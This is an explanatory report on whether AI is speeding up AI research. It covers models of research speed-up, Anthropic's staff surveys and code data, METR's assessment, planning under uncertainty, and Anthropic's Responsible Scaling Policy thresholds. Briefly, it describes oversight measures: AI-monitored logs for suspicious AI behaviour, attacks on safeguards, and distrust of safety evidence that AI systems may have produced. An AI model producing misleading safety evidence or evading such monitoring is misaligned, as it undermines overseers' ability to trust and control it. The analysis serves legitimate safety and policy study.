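1. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Help with research speeds up only the algorithms, so they have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to grow twice as fast. That follows if algorithms normally provide between half and two-thirds of progress. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.
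2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. If the computing power grows no faster than before, the labour speed-up has to be the square of the algorithmic one, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Good ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner, while the number of human researchers keeps growing at about its old rate. AI therefore has to help more and more just to keep the new pace going.
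4. After several months of faster progress, the help needed today is perhaps 10 times. Cotra calls this very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, so that they read, think, talk and write ten times faster. That would speed up research more than giving every researcher nine colleagues, who would need managing and would duplicate some of the work.

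Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* has a similar model with different numbers. It can be written as

P = a × L^b + (1 − a)

Here P is the pace of progress relative to before, L is how many times faster AI makes the researchers, and a is the share of normal progress that comes from algorithms. The exponent b sets how much extra labour helps when the computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster. Redwood Research sets a at about two-thirds and b at 0.55, but finds values of b from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. With a fixed at two-thirds, the labour speed-up needed to double progress is:

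| Value of b | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 times |
| 0.55 | 5.3 times |
| 0.5 (Cotra's assumption) | 6.3 times |
| 0.3 | 21 times |

Nobody has measured b well, and the answer depends heavily on it. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take roughly 40-fold help, about ten times the fourfold help its staff reported, which corresponds to a b of about 0.25 in this model. The 12-fold help that staff now report would make progress almost three times as fast with Redwood's numbers, but only about 1.6 times as fast with Anthropic's. The other numbers matter less. If AI accounts for 80% of the doubling, Redwood's 5.3 falls to 4.2, and if algorithms provide 80% of progress instead of two-thirds, it falls to 4.4.

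Redwood's formula also leaves out the diminishing returns in Cotra's third step. Including them raises the amount of help researchers need today, but nobody knows by how much.

### What Anthropic's own data add

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing an estimate of how much of its research AI performs. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it with figures on how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. According to Globaia, Anthropic divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and rated each one monthly on an Epoch AI scale from 0, for no AI, to 5, for full automation. At level 4, AI leads, doing most of the task from a high-level request, and a person approves the result.

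The share of work that Claude led rose from 1% in March 2026 to 12% in May and 26% in August. By August, AI was collaborating on or leading more than 90% of the work, whereas a year earlier it had mostly just assisted. None of the work was fully automated. Claude models rated the tasks, matching staff ratings exactly 59% of the time and coming within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task matched exactly only 35% of the time.

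These shares measure who does the work, not how fast it gets done. Redwood Research warns that a figure such as "AI does 90% of the work" is hard to convert into a speed-up and is much less useful to a company than researchers working ten times faster. If the shares stood for working time and AI-led tasks took people no time, people would finish the same work only 1.35 times as fast. To reach ten times, they would also have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast. That is possible, since AI collaborates on most of it, but the published shares don't demonstrate it.

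In Epoch AI's map of 62 research and engineering tasks at AI companies, which Globaia reproduces, AI already leads in writing code and launching training runs. People still decide what to work on, what to release and how to allocate computing power, with AI only helping them think. METR's November tests also suggest that people are still essential, because models struggled to design useful evaluations.

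#### What staff say about their own productivity

Surveys about speed rely on people's own estimates, and people judge their own speed poorly. Kwa (2026) cites a METR experiment from early 2025 that let open-source developers use AI on some randomly chosen tasks and not on others. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The models were much weaker then, and some of the developers had little experience with the tools.

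The fourfold productivity figure for Mythos Preview came from an informal opt-in poll with 130 responses. Redwood Research complained that outsiders couldn't tell what "productivity" meant in the poll, and guessed at the time that researchers were working about 1.55 times as fast.

METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, which appeared in the company's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. It also said Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based that judgment on other evidence.

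METR (2026) published its own survey in May. Participants reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work and 3 times in its speed. They put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR thinks even these answers may be too high. The difference between value and speed matters when interpreting the 12-fold figure from Anthropic's staff, because people can do a task much faster without producing much more value.

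#### What the volume of code shows

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher who led the original time-horizon paper, nevertheless argues that it says a good deal about researchers' speed. Kwa starts from a simple formula:

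U = M^β

If researchers used to spend half their time coding and now produce 8 times as much code, they get about 2.8 times as much done overall (the square root of 8).

Coding may not be what limits researchers, so Kwa tested cases in which coding and other work replace each other easily and cases in which they don't. If they don't, other work soon limits researchers as coding gets faster, and they spend less time on code. They would then have to write code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much, which frees enough time for other work that U is still 2.75. If coding can replace most other work, researchers spend nearly all their time on it, and writing code about four times as fast is enough. U is then about 3.1. The estimate changes little because the observed increase in code is close to 7.4, the value at which the larger speedup required when substitution is hard is cancelled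 out by the smaller benefit from each speedup.

The quality of the code is a bigger problem. AI may write more lines than a person would for the same task. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers with AI wrote about 1.8 times as much code (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.8 lowers the estimate to about 2. Researchers may also be producing code of little value, such as a polished tool for a one-off check, or enjoying coding more than they used to. Allowing for all this, Kwa estimates about 2.5 times from coding help alone. Others at METR disagree, and Kwa notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

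By Redwood's numbers, a speed-up of 2.5 times means overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. Kwa's estimate is for spring 2026 and leaves out help with work other than coding. METR's October figures imply that AI was making overall progress about 1.8 times as fast. The two results are compatible if AI's help kept growing over the summer, but Kwa's method alone does not support a tenfold speed-up of researchers.

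### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. It says that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR and Anthropic researchers were very unsure how to combine it. The assessment was also meant to check how Anthropic divides computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part before METR had reached any conclusions on it.

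Anthropic's public statements have been more reassuring than its private ones. In its August risk report, the company said that AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Its safety policy sets the threshold for dramatic acceleration at a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it allowed that the true figure might exceed two. From the private data, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

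Even the full evidence would cover only one company and mostly one kind of work. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report METR's concern that messier work may not have sped up as much. METR also considered the possibility that Anthropic's earlier scores understate the company's progress at the time, which would make the speedup look larger than it was. METR's team did not fully agree on the conclusions.

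Comparable figures from other companies would help most to fill these gaps, because they would show whether progress is also speeding up where researchers use different models. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several independent organisations work inside the company and monitor its measurements, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams.

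## When should an institution act before the evidence is firm?

Comparable figures from other AI companies may take months to appear, and models will keep improving in the meantime, so an institution that waits for firmer evidence can fall behind. In METR's work on time horizons, for example, ten months passed between the published hint of a faster trend and the published confirmation.

### What ten months of waiting cost

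In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues noted that the time horizon of AI models might have started doubling faster in 2024. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, this early evidence rested on six data points and suggested a doubling every three to five months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) confirmed a faster trend on 29 January 2026, 316 days later. At one doubling every 131 days, the best models' horizon doubled 2.4 times in between, from about one hour to a little over five.

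An institution that planned on seven-month doublings expected about 1.5 of those 2.4 doublings. The unexpected 0.9 equals almost four months of progress at the faster pace.

Suppose the institution needs a measure in place before models reach a 40-hour horizon, and the measure takes 18 months to prepare. Going from one hour to 40 hours takes 5.3 doublings. On the seven-month trend, models reach 40 hours in March 2028, so the institution thinks it can start as late as September 2026. On the 131-day trend, they reach it in February 2027. In that case, the institution finishes five months early if it starts at the hint, but more than five months late if it waits for the confirmation.

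The speed-up could also have been temporary. The LessWrong post predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and companies could no longer scale it up cheaply. Even so, two years of 3.5-month doublings would leave horizons about ten times longer than under the old trend. That is a lead of two years at the old pace, and it would remain if progress later slowed to that pace.

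### A threshold for acting

An institution that acts pays the cost of acting, C, whether or not the speed-up is real. If it doesn't act, it suffers a loss, L, only if the speed-up is real, which has probability p. Acting is better on average when

p × L > C, or p > C / L

Meteorologists call this the cost–loss rule and use it for questions such as when to grit the roads. A step that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20 is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 5%. If the step costs 10, the probability has to be above 50%.

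The simple rule assumes that the institution must act now or never. Often it can wait for confirmation and act then, though a late step prevents a smaller loss, L′. Acting now is worth pL − C. Waiting is worth p(L′ − C), because the institution pays only if the speed-up turns out to be real. Provided that L′ is larger than C, acting now is better when

p / (1 − p) > C / (L − L′)

| Step | Cost | Loss prevented now | Loss prevented after waiting | Threshold if now or never | Threshold if it can wait |
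|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 1 | 20 | 10 | 5% | 9% |
| Costly | 10 | 20 | 15 | 50% | 67% |

An institution that can wait for better evidence needs stronger evidence to justify acting now, whether the step is cheap or expensive, but the cheap step is still worth taking on weak evidence. The most important consideration is how much protection the institution would lose by waiting. If it would lose nothing, it should always wait.

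Being able to undo a step lowers the threshold for taking it. If the institution can recover R of the cost after a false alarm, the now-or-never threshold becomes (C − R) / (L − R). If it can recover 8 of the 10, the costly step is worth taking at a probability of 17% instead of 50%. Renting equipment with a break clause can therefore make sense long before buying it does.

The probability has to come from judgment. Kwa and colleagues report that o3 lay above the long-run trend with a p-value of 0.006, which means a model so far above the line would be rare if the trend hadn't changed, not that there was a 99.4% chance the trend had changed. A cautious planner in March 2025 might have put the chance at one in three, which clears both thresholds for the cheap step and neither for the costly one. By January 2026 the same planner could reasonably have said 80%, which clears all four.

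### Measure and prepare first

Better measurement is usually the first cheap step, and its value depends on the decision it informs. In the earlier example of the costly step, if the speed-up has a 40% chance of being real, an institution without more evidence does nothing and expects to lose 8 units. If it could find out for certain, it would act only when needed, spending 10 units 40% of the time, or 4 on average. A study is therefore worth at most 4 units. This limit peaks at 5 units when the probability is at the 50% threshold for acting, and falls to 1 at 90%, where the institution would act anyway. A study is worth nothing if its results arrive after the last useful date for acting.

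Anyone waiting for evidence can set an end date by deciding what to watch and for how long. In spring 2026, Todd judged it too early to say whether Claude Mythos Preview marked an acceleration, and named five things to watch over the next three months. These included whether the next one or two major models also beat the ECI trend and whether the price of renting AI chips, which had just risen 30% in four months, kept rising.

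Preparing early also reduces the delay from waiting for firmer evidence, because most lead time goes on work that an institution can do before committing to the plan. Suppose that 12 of the 18 months in the earlier example go on drafting, hiring and testing, and only the last six on steps that are hard to undo. An institution that began preparing in response to the March 2025 hint would have had METR's confirmation two months before it needed to commit. It would have finished in September 2026, the same month as if it had committed to everything at the start, and it could still have avoided most of the cost if the hint had proved false.

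### Where the rule breaks down

Nobody has a usable estimate of the loss from the worst outcomes. If a step costs 10 and estimates of the loss it prevents run from 15 to 500, the threshold for acting could be anywhere from 2% to 67%. If the loss is as large as human extinction, the threshold is so close to zero that almost any story seems to justify almost any cost, including stories that call for opposite actions. The rule is still useful for comparing steps, since a step that gives the same protection for a tenth of the cost is better whatever the loss is.

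Acting can also provoke rivals. A government may speed up its programme because it believes another is ahead, and the other may respond. The missile gap feared around 1960, for example, turned out not to exist. A rival's response does damage even if the original fear was wrong, so it counts against acting. If it adds 5 to the costly step's 10, the threshold rises from 50% to 75%.

A company that slows down alone prevents little, because its competitors carry on. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call instead for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. This has far greater total downsides than a lone pause but prevents a much larger share of the loss. It may therefore be justified on weaker evidence, though no single institution can do it alone.

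### How good have the forecasts been?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress over the past year and a half, so their recent errors don't give institutions a reason to discount a reported speed-up. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it.

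| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
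| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that what they predicted would happen in six months could be expected in six to 18 months. Not all the other forecasts were too low. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high, and most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

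One-year forecasts have also held up better than Todd's headline suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. Forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the best model scored 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, they expected 60% and the best model scored 72.6%. Their largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where their prediction was 20 percentage points too low. Overall, the one-year forecasts of benchmark scores were decent, and the clear misses were underestimates.

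Todd attributes many of the errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster trend since 2024 would last or revert. Todd's forecasts therefore often fell halfway between the two outcomes. That is a sensible way to limit the size of an error, but a poor basis for a plan. Over a year, horizons grow 3.4-fold if they double every 207 days and 6.9-fold if they double every 131 days, so a plan for 4.8-fold growth fits neither case.

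Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 was a similar compromise, as Cotra explains in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). The long-run trend implied just under 20 hours, and Cotra raised the forecast to 24 in case progress had sped up, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Fifteen days later, METR published its 131-day doubling time, which implies about 40 hours from the same starting point. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and Cotra's guess for December had risen to over 100 hours.

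### What it costs to follow every revision

An institution that expects surprises could revise its plans whenever forecasters revise their forecasts. The AI Futures Project's record shows what that would involve, because the group publishes its forecasts often and explains each change. Its members Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland forecast when AGI will arrive, which they define as AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the median dates they forecast up to January 2026, meaning the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving.

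Imagine an institution with a three-year programme that it wants to complete by Kokotajlo's median. It stops work whenever the latest date leaves more than a year to spare, and restarts when there is no time to spare. (The last two medians in the table are approximate.)

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Years left | What the institution does |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2027 | 2.5 | Starts at once |
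| April 2025 | 2028 | 3.2 | Continues |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 4.4 | Suspends the programme |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 4.9 | Stays suspended |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | 3.2 | Stays suspended, with 2.4 years of work left |
| November 2026 | Around the end of 2027 | 1.1 | Restarts |

An institution that ignored every revision after January 2025 would finish in January 2028, close to the November forecast's date for AGI. One that followed every revision would finish in spring 2029, about 15 months later, and would also have paid to dismantle and rebuild its team.

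AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous version did, mostly because the forecasters had rebuilt their model and now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Measured time horizons grew faster over the same year, doubling every 135 days by Greenblatt's estimate.

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their median dates about a year and a half earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They had switched to METR's new task suite, and Kokotajlo had cut the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to four. The August update changed little. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's Anthropic assessment that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given that less than a 4% chance. METR's findings contradicted the assumption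 that had moved the dates later in December 2025.

Even the November revision is open to dispute. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people are updating too quickly. METR's assessment concerns AI research, and systems that automate it might still stall in fields where data are hard to collect. Anthropic has also probably given its researchers more computing power for experiments. If that computing power grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Tadepalli also doubts the large speed-ups that staff report. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff, which Tadepalli converts to a labour speed-up of about 1.3 times.

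Mowshowitz complains of the opposite mistake, reacting too late. People who changed their minds in November had ignored Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which was published six weeks before METR's assessment and put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

Planners don't have to settle this dispute if they plan for a range of dates. From November 2020 to November 2026, Kokotajlo's medians all fell between 2027 and the end of 2030, so an institution that had prepared for any date in that range would not have needed to stop or restart. Institutions still have to choose whose range to use, since Lifland's median in January 2026 was 2035, four years after Kokotajlo's. They should also read the forecasts themselves rather than rely on news coverage. The AI Futures Project complained that newspapers exaggerated the delay by comparing its old most likely year, 2027, with a new median.

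Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes the crucial events will come in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't.

### Preparing without a forecast

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject planning around predicted capabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, like electricity or the internet, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They also think nobody can estimate the probability of AI catastrophes well enough to base policy on it, which would leave the threshold rule without a reliable value for p.

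They recommend resilience instead, meaning improving society's ability to cope with whatever happens. Their examples include early-warning systems, AI incident reporting, whistleblower protection and help for software developers who use AI to defend their systems. They oppose drastic measures aimed at superintelligence, such as restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies, because these would concentrate power and create single points of failure if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

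The forecasting record partly supports them. Benchmark scores far exceeded expectations, while GDP and employment changed little. But adoption has also been faster than forecasters expected. By Todd's figures, AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, while most forecasters had expected 4%.

The AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that slow adoption elsewhere does not hold back AI companies, which can use their models for research as soon as they have trained them. METR's findings at Anthropic strengthen that reply. Tadepalli's doubt about fields where data are hard to collect weakens the further argument that automated research would transform the economy.

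Resilience measures also need a schedule. Training staff, replacing old software and setting up an incident-reporting office all take time, and an institution with a limited budget has to choose which to do first. An institution that ignores the pace of AI in its planning can choose the right measures and still finish them too late.

The two camps disagree less about early steps than about the future of AI. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), members of both agreed that transparency and auditing are useful, and that governments should build the capacity to track AI development and watch for a secret, self-reinforcing burst of AI progress inside a company. These steps require little sacrifice and help under either forecast. The camps disagree mainly about drastic measures such as a pause, which do little good if AI proves to be a normal technology and may come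 too late if institutions wait to find out.

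## What have AI companies done when their own progress sped up?

AI companies learn of a speed-up before anyone outside does, and Anthropic had promised in writing to respond to one. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, includes a trigger based on the pace of AI progress. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a document for its sale of shares that it had reached this trigger. It based the decision on models it expected to build, not on any it already had.

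### What counts as a doubling

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), there are two ways to cross the threshold for automated research. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Or AI progress could undergo a "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at twice the earlier pace. The new pace has to be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
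- Automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general gains in productivity.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which training computation triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 9-fold. Twice that pace means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9, or 81-fold growth. If G is the normal yearly growth and m is the pace relative to normal, yearly growth at the new pace is

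G^m

Taking "double" to mean 18-fold would set the bar at only 1.3 times the normal pace. Doubling the pace while computation still only tripled would require algorithms to become 27 times as efficient in a year, as much as in three normal years. Cotra's estimate that algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress follows the same logic.

Because m is an exponent, a small error in it greatly changes the estimated growth in effective compute. At 1.97 times the normal pace, effective compute in Anthropic's example grows 76-fold. METR's interval for the speed-up in Anthropic's benchmark scores, 1.5 to 2.8 times, corresponds to growth of 27-fold to 470-fold. Evidence this imprecise can show that a company is near the threshold, but not whether the company has crossed it.

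Whether an acceleration threshold is met depends as much on the baseline as on the measured rate. Anthropic's first such threshold, written in October 2024, used the average rate of progress from early 2018 to early 2024, according to the wording reproduced in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Version 3.4 of the policy uses the fastest extended progress without significant help from AI, which can include the faster pace that began with reasoning models. On Epoch AI's public index, doubling the rate from before April 2024 means reaching 16 points a year, while doubling the rate since then means reaching 30. The newer baseline is harder to double, but it is fairer because a threshold for automated research shouldn't be triggered by a speed-up that people produced. On Anthropic's internal index, the rise from 15 to 29 points a year falls just short of double.

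### How the policy changed

Anthropic published nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Five of them changed the rules on acceleration or on what follows from it.

| Date | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Separated the automation of entry-level research from dramatic acceleration |
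| February 2026 | 3.0 | Separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | Specified that the pace of capabilities has to double, not the productivity of researchers |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Excluded cases in which AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere |

Anthropic (2026) explains the longer interval in its log of policy updates. It says it finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline and that the extra time made them better. It also found that a three-month cycle pushed teams to favor frequent testing over thorough testing.

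Unfortunately, Anthropic doubled the interval from three months to six in the same year that progress sped up. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows 1.3-fold in three months and 1.8-fold in six. If it doubles every four months, it grows 2.8-fold in six.

A second trigger partly made up for this by requiring Anthropic to evaluate its models again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. That takes 7.6 months at 9-fold annual growth and 3.8 months at 81-fold, so evaluations would automatically become more frequent when progress sped up. Version 3.4 mostly returns to a calendar schedule. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, its public assessment of the dangers of its models, every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from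 misalignment or automated research.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later it published the rewritten policy.

Before version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 replaced this promise with a list of plans that Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of its competitors, and a list of more demanding measures that it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone.

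The rewrite also introduced an ambiguity. It described the acceleration threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. On that reading, Anthropic would already have crossed the threshold by its own staff's estimate, since staff in an informal poll that spring put their productivity gain at fourfold. Version 3.1 ruled that reading out. This restored the original idea and did not raise the threshold, because the October 2024 wording had also been about growth in effective compute.

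The July change covers the case where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose good ideas became harder to find, which would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools brought it back to its old level. Researchers would depend heavily on AI, yet the measured pace would be unchanged. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, since the slowdown and the help from AI might continue to cancel out. It concedes that the onset of self-reinforcing progress has "proven difficult to operationalize".

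### From "less than 2" to the threshold

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and recommended that the company publish more leading indicators, which change before results do. Benchmark scores are lagging indicators, because the research behind a model is already over by the time the model sets a record.

Anthropic included leading indicators in its August report and put the speed-up at less than two. METR calculated 1.97 from the private version of the report. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic was also less confident than before that it was still below the threshold. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

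The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, so the disagreement was about how to present a result so close to the threshold. METR did not accuse Anthropic of hiding that a model had crossed it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the mid-July models had not crossed the threshold.

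Anthropic's position then changed within about two weeks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public, dates from 26 October. Zinner compares it with two later amendments and with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2:

| Date | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
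| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time in the past, and might "imminently" reach the threshold |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain about this |
| 10 November | Anthropic had reached the threshold, judging by future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two entries are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where Anthropic expects its research to go. Version 3.4 allows for this by counting a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. This makes sense for a trigger that relies on lagging indicators. METR dates the faster trend to October 2025, 13 months before Anthropic's decision. Part of that delay was reasonable, since METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but a rule that waited for firm benchmark results would have triggered even later.

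Outsiders can't check a decision that is based on a company's expectations. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Zinner points out that forecasts for future models were among the material that METR could not publish because of Anthropic's redactions. Applying a threshold set at a factor of two requires an estimate of the speedup's size. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote in response to METR's assessment that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

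Others had reached the same conclusion from less information. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra, who compared METR's report with the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic disclosed the decision in its share prospectus. Two days later, Zinner looked for a separate announcement in the company's newsroom and on its policy page and found none. Anthropic's safety policy commits it to discussing its thresholds in Risk Reports, but the next one was not due until early 2027. A company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, whereas its safety policy is voluntary. The share sale probably brought the decision to light sooner than the policy would have.

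### What reaching the threshold requires

Version 3.4 lists what Anthropic will do at this threshold:

- Carry out ambitious research projects on security, meant to protect its models against the best-resourced attackers in the world.
- Keep central logs of all critical AI development, which it calls an "eyes on everything" state, and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and training that departs from its published principles.
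- Assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings.
- Become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug-bounty programme, which pays people to find them.
- Publish Risk Reports on all this, with a review by at least one independent expert.

Some of this work began before November. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) marks the bug-bounty goal as complete on 6 October, almost three months early. The company built an automated system for attacking its safeguards and compared the results with those of bug bounties that ran from April to September. The goal applied only to the filters against chemical and biological weapons, and the comparison covered only the biological ones.

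The measures recommended to the industry go much further. A developer at this threshold should be able to make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should be able to argue the same about its own employees, including the chief executive. It should also show that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own, and treat the evidence for this as suspect, because AI systems may have produced much of it. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

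Two stronger obligations apply only if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses the automated-research threshold. The first is to obtain a full outside review of any Risk Report that covers such a model and leaves out information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Reviewers receive the report with almost nothing removed, have 30 days to comment publicly and must have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has to approve the choice of reviewer and can request a review at any time. But the November decision was about future models, and Anthropic does not consider Mythos 5.2 to have crossed the threshold, so the review requirement may not apply until a later model does.

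The second obligation is to delay development, and it depends on rivals:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
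| One competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Expected models count in the first situation, so the November decision could satisfy half of it. The other half requires clear evidence that no rival is close, which Anthropic could hardly have had when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the public ECI in the autumn. The second situation requires good information about safety inside every leading competitor. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. So as of late 2026, the policy probably did not require Anthropic to delay anything.

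The policy also sets no deadlines for the listed work and doesn't specify what happens if progress reaches three or four times its old pace before the work is complete. Anthropic suggests in it that earlier thresholds, which would be easier to measure and would trigger lighter measures, might be sensible, but it has not added any. In the November filing, it wrote that it was still evaluating the implications of its decision. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

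### Did the commitments soften?

Critics argue that Anthropic relaxed its promises as they became expensive to keep. According to techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the 2023 version of Anthropic's safety framework contained one commitment that really bound the company: to pause development if its models outpaced its ability to keep them safe. The newsletter says Anthropic dropped that commitment before filing to sell shares. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

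Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found the same priorities in the October filing. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic tells investors that its business will lose to rivals unless it builds AI that improves itself, and that it won't slow frontier AI development on its own. Mowshowitz also notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

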